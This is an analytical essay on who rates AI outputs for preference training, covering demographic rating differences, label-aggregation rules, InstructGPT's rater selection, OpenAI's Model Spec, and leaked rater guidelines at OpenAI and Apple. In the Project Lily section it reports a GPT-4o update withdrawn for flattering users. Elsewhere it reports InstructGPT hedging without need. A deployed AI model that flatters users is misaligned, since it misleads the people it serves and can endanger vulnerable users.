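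The result arises largely because five labels give an imprecise estimate of a group's view. If 40% of women would call a comment toxic, the average of five women's yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.048, so it is typically off by about 22 percentage points. A model's estimate can be off by the same amount and still be as accurate as that average. This is a serious reason not to assume that a handful of human labels represents a group.

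A model can estimate a group's average rating well even though personas fail, because it can judge the comment well without knowing how the group differs from others. When Amin and colleagues tested estimates of the difference between men's and non-binary people's ratings of the same comments, people were more accurate than most of the models. The models' errors also grew as groups became smaller or more narrowly defined, and those are the groups from which real raters are hardest to recruit. Amin and colleagues add that some decisions require the affected people to take part, however accurate the estimate.

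### What a prompt allows outsiders to test

A developer can publish a judge's prompt in full, and others can run it on the same items or change one sentence and compare the results. Nobody can do this with human raters who have dispersed. Even a developer that pays for human labels cannot be sure of getting them, because some contractors secretly use AI. Testing a prompt is also cheap. Labeling the 3,000 tweets three times under one design cost Reiter and colleagues between $0.18 and $0.83 with GPT-4o-mini and between $3 and $14 with GPT-5.4. They have put all their labels online in a tool that shows which tweets' labels change when the setup changes.

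These advantages depend on how much the developer publishes. Anyone can read and reuse Anthropic's constitution for free, so critics can dispute its principles. To reproduce the labels made from it, they would also need the exact grading prompts, model version and settings. Reiter and colleagues want developers to record these details and the date, and to report the range of results from several reasonable designs. A critic could then show that a different prompt would have changed the labels, though the developer would still have no duty to justify its choice. Critics can no longer test even a complete record if the company withdraws or silently updates the model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

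## Models trained on different groups' ratings

Differences between raters affect a chatbot's users only if they persist through training. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, training removed much of the variation between screen layouts, and it might also remove variation between groups of people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training copies of the same models on ratings from one group at a time. The copies' behavior differed by only a few percentage points, and the rule for combining conflicting ratings had a larger effect.

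### Ratings from two countries

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. The later experiments used two of these qualities, toxicity and emotional awareness. Toxicity meant rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on a group. Emotional awareness meant recognizing and considering the user's emotions.

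All the prompts were about gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model without safety filtering wrote the responses. For some responses, the researchers had told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, meaning that men's odds of choosing a higher toxicity category were 18% lower. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants. If half of liberals and half of white participants saw emotional awareness in a response, about 56% of conservatives and 59% of Black participants would.

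These differences are small but probably real. Seven of the 70 comparisons between groups had p-values of about 0.01 or less, when chance alone would produce about one. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics, race, age or country. Sap and colleagues had found political differences in ratings of posts about race, a subject these prompts did not cover.

Raters disagreed about 85.3% of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs. The figure is high partly because it counts any difference, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Each pair had about three raters, and three people choosing among five options at random would disagree 96% of the time.

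People in the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters. This fits the finding from the eight safety datasets that group membership explains little of the disagreement among raters. Some of the disagreement may arise because individuals are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who compared the same two chatbot answers twice preferred the same one both times in only 68% of 75 repeated comparisons.

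### One group's ratings at a time

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models, which means they trained them further on a small dataset. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce whichever of two responses to a prompt raters scored higher. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

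Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher on it than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

The models were trained with DPO, which uses only which of two responses scored better, so a group that is stricter about everything would produce nearly the same training data as a lenient one. The groups' values could make the models differ only if the groups ranked some responses differently. The 18% gap between men and women doesn't show how often that happened.

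The models may also differ because the two groups rated different responses. Each participant rated five randomly drawn responses, and only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by race used at most 690 ratings from each group. Two random sets of that size would share only about a third of their responses. The results were consistent across the seven models, but all seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings, so a quirk in either set could have affected them all.

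Earlier researchers guarded against this. Orlikowski and colleagues shuffled people among groups to see what difference remained. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) compared toxicity classifiers trained on men's and women's labels, using comments that both groups had labeled and repeatedly drawing new samples of raters. Ali and colleagues used neither check.

### Who scored the trained models?

GPT-4o-mini judged which models were more emotionally aware, and its judgments may match some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gave ratings closer to those of white raters, and they cite a study in which two proprietary models' ratings were furthest from those of Black raters. If GPT-4o-mini has the same tendency, it would favor a model trained on white participants' ratings, even if Black users preferred the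 other model. This objection applies less to the comparison between men and women, because the models' ratings were about equally close to both groups' ratings.

Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. This shows the scores are roughly sensible, but not that they are equally accurate for every group's preferences. A more direct test would have Black and white participants compare the two trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote which answer.

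Training a model on a group's data does not always bring it closer to that group, so the effect needs to be tested. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), fine-tuning on German data improved the match with German subgroups' survey answers in only 18 of 48 comparisons. Fine-tuning on Mexican data did no better for Mexican subgroups.

### Five ways to combine five ratings

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings but varied the rule for combining them. Suppose five people rate how strongly they agree that a response is toxic, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and answer 2, 5, 5, 4 and 1. The table shows what each rule would produce from these answers, and how much training under that rule reduced the models' toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

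| Rule | What enters the training data in this example | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 2, 5, 5, 4 and 1, as separate ratings | 0.242 |
| Average | 3 (the average is 3.4, rounded) | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 5, the most frequent rating | 0.158 |
| Random selection | One person's rating, such as the first person's 2 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | Nothing, because the raters disagreed | 0.039 |

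Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 / 0.158 = 1.53), and averaging them worked about as well. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but an average doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. Both methods let every rating affect the result, which may explain their advantage over majority voting.

Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because each response had so few raters. When three people gave three different ratings, the researchers broke the tie at random. In those cases, majority voting is the same as random selection, which would explain why the two rules had such similar results. Majority voting might do better with ten or more raters per response. Full consensus left little training data. If raters agreed on about 15% of the pairs, only about 260 pairs remained, while keeping everything provided 5,475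 ratings.

Other experiments suggest that models can learn from conflicting labels, but they don't settle whether every rater should count equally. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of a chatbot in public use, found that reward models trained on conflicting labels still predicted unanimous judgments well. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of 227 raters was and gave less weight to those it estimated to be less reliable. This raised one model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot quality, from 36.7 to 41.1. But someone with a minority view can look unreliable, so such weighting may suppress the views that Ali and colleagues want to preserve.

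A model can become less toxic without representing more people's views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. In the experiment, switching from majority voting to keeping all ratings changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. Disclosing raters' demographics is therefore not enough, because outsiders also need to know how the developer combined the ratings, which had the larger effect here.

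### Rating scales and the starting model

Models trained on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for binary ones. The five-point reduction was 0.044 (about 22%) larger than the binary one, but some of the differences between groups were at least as large.

Participants all answered on a five-point scale. The researchers shortened the scale afterwards by converting the answers, and they left out neutral ones for the binary version. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by simplifying existing ratings. People might answer differently if they had only two options. Some of the loss occurs because a response rated "agree" and one rated "strongly agree" are tied on a binary scale, so DPO can't learn from the difference. The strength of an opinion may also indicate how stable it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*,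 people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, although with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

All seven models were versions without safety filtering, so they had a lot of toxicity to remove. Training only on ratings of emotional awareness reduced toxicity by about 0.146, almost as much as training on majority votes about toxicity. Much of the improvement may therefore come from teaching the models to avoid crude answers that most raters dislike. A commercial chatbot that has already had safety training would have less room to improve, and the rule for combining ratings might matter less.

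### How training can exaggerate a majority

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mixture of opinions more tightly. They took survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats and Republicans. They trained three models on mixtures in which one group supplied from none to all of the answers. If a model trained on 70% Democratic answers gave the Democratic answer to 85% of the questions where its answer matched either party's, it would have amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

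The models amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. On other questions, they shifted in the same direction but less strongly. Having the models reason before answering reduced the amplification. These conditions were artificial, because each group gave a single answer to each question and the researchers had removed every question on which the groups agreed. Real ratings overlap much more, so a model trained on them has a smaller group difference to amplify.

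The training method mattered too. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favor those with above-average rewards. When they trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, training that ended with GRPO amplified imbalances the least. A method that responds more strongly to ratings may remove more toxicity and give a majority more influence.

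A later developer may find it hard to undo the imbalance. When a model already favored one party, further training to imitate a balanced set of answers removed the preference, but DPO on balanced data left most of it in place. Smaller models trained on the first model's outputs also acquired the preference, even when those outputs contained no explicit opinion questions. Raters' views can therefore influence models whose developers never hired those raters and may not know who they were.

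### Which groups prefer different chatbots?

Developers also use people's preferences to decide which finished model is best. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models for HUMAINE, a public ranking of chatbots. Each person chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once and judged which was better.

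Rankings of the models varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. The study did not examine gender, the trait that predicted toxicity ratings in Ali and colleagues' data.

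Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in preferences could move them several places. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

The results provide little evidence about moral disagreement, because most conversations were requests for information and 65% of judgments were ties when people compared the models on trust, ethics and safety. Age may instead affect what people find useful, though Ali and colleagues' study found no steady trend. Participants aged 51 to 60 gave lower helpfulness ratings than those aged 18 to 30, but participants over 60 did not. *HumT DumT* (2025) found no significant differences between demographic groups in how much they liked a human-like tone in the PRISM conversations.

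### Whose opinions do chatbots express?

Before these experiments, researchers had looked for raters' influence in finished models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options, the match is

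1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 |
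| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model trained on feedback was relatively closer to liberals and people with high incomes, but it matched all four groups less well than davinci did. It usually gave one answer a probability above 99%, while real groups are divided. Suppose 60% of liberals answer "yes" and 40% "no". A model that always answers "yes" gives their most common answer but scores only 0.6, whereas one that answers "yes" half the time scores 0.9.

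Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied a similar method to seven publicly available reward models and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. This seems to contradict the earlier finding about feedback, but Occhipinti and colleagues warn that spread-out predictions tend to score better against groups with spread-out answers, even when they don't reflect the group's views any better. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores could therefore seem closest to the most divided groups.

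Newer chatbots still often lean toward Democrats, but the result depends on the test. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated the poll test on GPT-4.1, which scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. Most models in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) supported posts by Democratic politicians and opposed those by Republicans. However, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that most models agreed most with Swiss center and center-right parties.

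The raters' demographics may partly explain such leanings. In 2023, the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the workers the company had described a year earlier, who were young and mostly college-educated, with almost none over 65. But the opinions of people over 65 were also a poor match for the models that had no feedback training, so the lack of older raters can't fully explain the mismatch. Santurkar and colleagues caution that their results do not show who rated the models' answers, because OpenAI had not published the data or the raters' demographics for its commercial systems.

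## OpenAI's raters and guidelines, published and leaked

OpenAI used to publish far more about its raters than it does now. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) included a voluntary survey of 21 raters, a varied group that leaned white and American. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they chose the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, what instructions they gave them, and how often the raters disagreed. Since then, outsiders have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave and, in September 2026, on documents leaked to a journalist.

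### The people behind InstructGPT

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 others, or roughly 830 per person. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the average rater supplied roughly 5,000 to 30,000 preference labels. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person label each comparison, so they could rarely tell from the data whether another rater would have disagreed.

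Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey. Fourteen were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. The nationality percentages correspond to 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what AI developers disclose, wrongly describes 53% of the raters as based in Southeast Asia. That figure is the share who gave their ethnicity as "Southeast Asian". Only four of the 18 were nationals of a Southeast Asian country, but the published categories include none for South Asians, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose "Southeast Asian".

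About half of the raters didn't answer the survey, so graduates could have made up anywhere from 43% of the team, if none of the nonrespondents had a degree, to 95%, if all of them did. The survey also had no questions about political or moral beliefs, although Sap and colleagues had found that raters' attitudes predicted their ratings of racist posts much better than their race did.

### A test scored against the researchers' own answers

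Applicants had to pass a screening test. They flagged sensitive material, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political content, and ranked answers to the same prompt by quality. The researchers generally looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels for the same material. Applicants then wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a target of 6.

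OpenAI's researchers wanted a team that could recognize offense to many different groups, but they could not legally hire people by demographic traits. They instead asked applicants to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results.

Such a test removes careless applicants, but it can also remove careful ones with different values. Suppose two applicants are equally careful, and the first agrees with the researchers on 85% of the items. The second holds the opposite view on a fifth of the items and so agrees on only 15% of those. The second applicant's overall agreement is

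0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 15% = 71%,

which falls short of the cut-off. Nothing in the score distinguishes this person from someone who skimmed the instructions.

The raters who passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ignoring ties, two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so this is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A second group from the same companies, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have rated different material, so screening did not necessarily lower agreement, but there is no sign that screening raised it.

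The second group of raters was used to check whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the original model, about as often as the training raters did. The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than individual quirks. But all the raters in these comparisons had signed up with one of two labor suppliers, so the results don't show how well the model suited people who would never sign up for such work.

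### Opposite priorities in training and testing

The paper printed long excerpts from the raters' instructions. Raters had to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and the instructions gave examples of each. A helpful answer should not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise. Harm included damage to people, property, the environment and important institutions.

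For most tasks, raters were supposed to rank a more truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. They could reverse this order if the more helpful answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they had to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This standard leaves room for personal and cultural expectations, since people differ in how frank or deferential they like an assistant to be.

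These were the instructions for testing the finished model. Raters labeling the training data had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers wrote that the testing priorities were what they really cared about, but that teaching a model when to refuse required difficult decisions, which they left for later. The resulting model usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Anyone who read only the printed excerpt would get the training priorities backwards, though the paper explains the difference elsewhere.

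InstructGPT had a habit of hedging unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and they suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same. They did not test this by changing the instruction. Outsiders can propose this kind of explanation only if they know what the raters were told.

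All 19 people who answered a satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions were clear. The raters still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, so people can find a guideline clear and yet apply it differently.

### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model had learned the preferences of particular groups rather than those of humanity as a whole. It had learned the preferences of the raters, which depended partly on their being paid for the work. It had also learned those of the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers had an influence too, because they wrote most of the prompts for which raters ranked answers. Many of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks.

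The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. They doubted that averaging raters' preferences was always fair, and suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. They also listed accountability as an unsolved problem. Critics could use the facts in the paper to object to the choice of raters, but they had nobody to appeal to.

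### Rules for behavior, without the raters

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the raters' instructions a political issue. Critics accused the chatbot of favoring the left. In one widely shared example, it wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but declined to write one praising Donald Trump. In February 2023 OpenAI responded with a post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, and released an excerpt from its raters' guidelines on controversial topics.

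Under these guidelines, the chatbot should describe several viewpoints without siding with a party or judging a group to be good or bad. If a user asked for an argument for burning more fossil fuels, the chatbot should write one without qualifications. It should not argue in its own voice for ideas or acts that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery, but it could describe what their supporters believed.

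The excerpt showed critics that OpenAI had not told raters to favor the left, but not whether raters applied the rules evenly. Raters still had to decide, for example, whether an argument for communism or for a past war counted as defending something that had caused many deaths. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that raters fill the gaps in a brief rule with their own opinions. OpenAI acknowledged that the raters themselves might be a source of bias, and said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about them. More than two years later, *Decoding Alignment* found no information about the raters for GPT-4 and the work that followed.

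In May 2024 OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. It planned to have researchers and raters use it as a guideline when producing RLHF data. When instructions conflict, the Spec gives priority first to OpenAI's, then to those of developers who build products on its models, then to users'. It also gives many examples of better and worse answers. Later versions include a rule against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them to please them. OpenAI has since surveyed members of the public about some of the Spec's rules.

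A document like this makes some criticism much easier. Critics can cite its rule against flattery and use examples to argue that ChatGPT breaks it, or they can object to the rule's wording. Before 2024, they often could not tell whether an answer they disliked was a mistake or what OpenAI wanted.

But the same principle can produce different labels, depending on how raters are told to apply it. To enforce the rule against flattery, one team might tell raters to deduct a point for every compliment, while another might penalize only praise that the user's work doesn't deserve. Both would be following the Spec, yet they would give opposite labels to an answer that correctly calls an essay excellent. The Spec also does not identify the raters, describe their rating scale or explain how the company combines conflicting judgments. People may not have made the judgments at all. *Deliberative Alignment*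 (2024) reports that OpenAI's researchers taught models the text of safety rules directly and used another model to grade the answers.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It made faithfulness the foundation and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) argued that more capable models need judgment where instructions run out. Broad values may well guide a capable model better than a long list of rules, but they are harder for outsiders to check because almost any tone can be defended as "care". The public guidance on style shrank only weeks after leaked documents had shown that raters were working from detailed instructions on the same subject.

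### Project Lily

Joseph Cox, a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, obtained the documents and reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to rate answers to real ChatGPT prompts. A contractor reads a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of generated answers. According to one guide, answers should be written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

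According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarizes the leak, contractors also look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and "AI-speak". They don't grade accuracy, apart from obvious mistakes. The chatbot may write "I found some information" but must not claim to have lived a human life with phrases such as "as a chef, I like to" or "I know what that's like".

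The rule about human experience is fairly easy to apply, but the one about warmth is not. Suppose a user whose father has just died asks how to cancel the father's phone contract. One answer offers condolences and then lists the steps, and another lists only the steps. A rater may find the condolences kind, or hollow coming from a machine. The word "appropriately" leaves the choice to the rater, so it matters who the raters are. In the ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, conservatives tended to see more emotional awareness in chatbot answers than liberals did, and Black participants tended to see more than white participants did.

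Contractors on Project Lily sometimes have more context than the InstructGPT raters, who could not see the circumstances in which a prompt was written. A summary above the prompt may describe what the user has previously used ChatGPT for and where the user may live. This can help a rater work out what the user wants, but it can also let the rater's assumptions about that kind of person influence the rating. When Sap and colleagues told raters the likely race of a tweet's author, the ratings changed.

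In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update flattered users. It later attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other rewards that limited flattery. Lawsuits cited by Cox allege that the model's sycophancy contributed to several suicides. A written rule against sycophancy overrides what some users rate highly. There are good reasons for such a rule, but it reflects the company's judgment about what is good for users, and the contractors apply that judgment on its behalf.

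A Project Lily contractor called the work "very rote", according to Tech Times UK, and complained that the rules kept changing and often conflicted. Pay was reportedly more than $50 an hour. InstructGPT's instructions also changed during the project, but its researchers published the main reversal in priorities. If Project Lily's rules changed as often as the contractor said, a single leaked guide cannot show which rule produced a given rating.

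OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Contractors do not see usernames. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats. After 404 Media's article appeared, OpenAI pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have switched on the relevant setting.

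### When someone else chooses the label

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on a much larger workforce. According to an internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. They are not allowed to use AI to do the work, but two of the three contractors Cox interviewed said people had lost their jobs for it. One said this happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

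Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so.

Other contractors check for repetitive words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They also must not tell suspects what raised the suspicion, because that would make cheating easier to hide. This makes it hard for an honest contractor who happens to write like a chatbot to defend themselves.

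Secret use of AI makes any record of who the raters were less reliable. If a Bangladeshi contractor pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits the chatbot's choice, a demographic survey will count the label as a Bangladeshi's. But the label may reflect the chatbot's preferences, and Occhipinti and colleagues found that the preferences of most of the models they tested were closer to white raters' judgments.

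These labels also distort the data differently from careless ones. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, and a tenth of the labels secretly come from chatbots that always choose the more polished one. That answer's share rises from 50% to 55%, but it would have stayed at 50% if those labels had been random. Contractors who use the same few chatbots can all skew the labels in the same direction, and hiring more of them will not cancel the effect.

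Deliberate sabotage is harder to assess. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. This is one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't establish that OpenAI's data were affected.

A rough calculation supports that doubt. Say 80% of honest raters prefer the better of two answers, but 5% of the pool chooses at random and another 5% deliberately reverses the honest choice. The better answer then gets

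0.90 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% + 0.05 × 20% = 75.5%.

Under the usual formula for reward models, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 1.13, and the better answer still scores higher. Sabotage would do more damage on questions where raters are closely divided or in a small dataset, especially if only one person labels each comparison.

### What outsiders knew in 2022 and in 2026

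| | InstructGPT in 2022 | ChatGPT in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | About 40 | Hundreds on Project Lily, and more than 10,000 on some projects |
| Who they were | Survey of 19 people's gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education | No survey of raters for GPT-4 or later work that *Decoding Alignment* could find in 2025 |
| How the company chose them | Published test and approximate cut-offs | A general statement from Mercor about "expertise and judgement" |
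| Working instructions | Long excerpts, published by the researchers | Fragments, published by journalists |
| Intended behavior | Brief definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless | A detailed public Model Spec |
| Agreement between raters | 72.6% | Not public |

Outsiders in 2026 know much more than they once did about how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but much less about the people who judge that behavior. Ten thousand contractors at several companies are harder to survey than 40, but that can explain only part of the change. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share with a university degree, or the share who call themselves conservative, to within about five percentage points.

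Leaks are a poor substitute for such a survey. A source passes on whatever documents are at hand, and outsiders can't tell how typical or current they are. But unlike a company's own account, leaks can include rules that the company did not intend to defend in public. In this case, the publicity made OpenAI point users to a help page about their data, but OpenAI did not have to explain why it had chosen these raters or what it considers an appropriate amount of warmth.

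## Leaked political guidance for raters at Apple and xAI

The documents leaked from OpenAI mostly concerned tone. Those leaked from Apple and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also covered politics, including how raters should handle answers about diversity programs and whether they should look for "woke" ideas. Reporters obtained the instructions but not the ratings or the models trained on them, so the leaks are much better evidence of what the companies asked raters to do than of what their chatbots learned.

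### How Apple's raters scored an answer

Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a confidential 170-page guideline, version 3.3, dated January 27, 2025. Apple wrote it for people who rate digital assistants' answers. A rater first checks whether the user's request is clear and appropriate. The rater then scores each answer separately on following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and satisfaction, and finally compares two answers.

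Here, a "truthful" answer must be accurate and, if the user has supplied a text, rely on that text alone. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article about a bridge, and the assistant adds the correct year the bridge opened, which the article leaves out. The rater should mark the summary "not truthful", even though everything in it is true. The rule is sensible for summaries, but anyone who later used these labels as a record of factual accuracy would misread them.

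Raters label answers as "not harmful", "maybe harmful" or "clearly harmful". The eight categories of harm include encouragement of suicide, illegal advice, disinformation and "intolerant" content, which covers hate speech, prejudice and bias. Another of the eight is anything related to Apple's brand, people or products. A "harmful" label can therefore mean that an answer endangers the user or that it involves Apple's commercial interests.

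Satisfaction is an overall score with four levels. The rating software doesn't allow "highly satisfying" for an answer that isn't fully truthful, ignores instructions, is badly written or is even slightly harmful. When comparing two answers, Apple's raters should always rank a truthful and harmless one above a misleading or harmful one, whereas OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT could make exceptions for a much more helpful answer. Apple's raters, like OpenAI's, should also ask themselves which answer they would rather receive.

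Under these rules, the definition of harm strongly influences preference labels. Suppose a user asks for the main arguments against diversity programs, and one answer gives them while the other politely avoids the subject. A rater who considers the first answer slightly harmful can't call it highly satisfying and has to rank it below the second, while a rater who sees no harm in it can prefer it for following the instructions. If Apple moves one kind of statement into or out of the harm categories, the preference label can reverse even though the answers and the raters' opinions stay the same.

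### What changed in March 2025

In September 2025 Politico reported that Apple had revised its political guidance soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, about 200 people work on the project in the Barcelona office of TransPerfect, a translation and data-labeling company. Politico compared the guidelines these workers used between 2024 and early 2025 with a version Apple issued in March. The table combines details from 9to5Mac, AppleInsider and MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense*.

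| Subject | Earlier guidelines | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful, and "characterized by a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | No such section, but discrimination is still harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sensitive topics | LGBTQ+ rights, gun control and disputed territories in general | The same, plus diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
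| A user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical" | Possible discrimination based on political affiliation | "Radical" may seem inflammatory, and applying it to a whole group can be stereotyping |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

The January guideline that Search Engine Land obtained still listed "intolerant" content as a harm, which fits Politico's dates. But it is 170 pages long and the March document is 125, so they may be separate documents rather than versions of the same one.

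Some of these changes are weak evidence that Apple wanted to please Trump. The earlier guidelines, like the revised ones, treated the question about his supporters as an unfair generalization. The number of mentions of Trump means little without context, and 9to5Mac notes that the revision did not change how the model should ultimately behave regarding him. The removal of "intolerance" and "systemic racism" fits the accusation better, because the administration was attacking diversity policies at the time, though the timing can't establish a motive.

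Apple told Politico that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false". Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's co-chief executive, also rejected the report, saying that his company had received more than 70 guideline updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. Apple did not deny the specific changes, and Shawe did not specify which claims he was rejecting. A company can keep a general policy against harmful content while changing what its raters count as harmful, which will change the labels.

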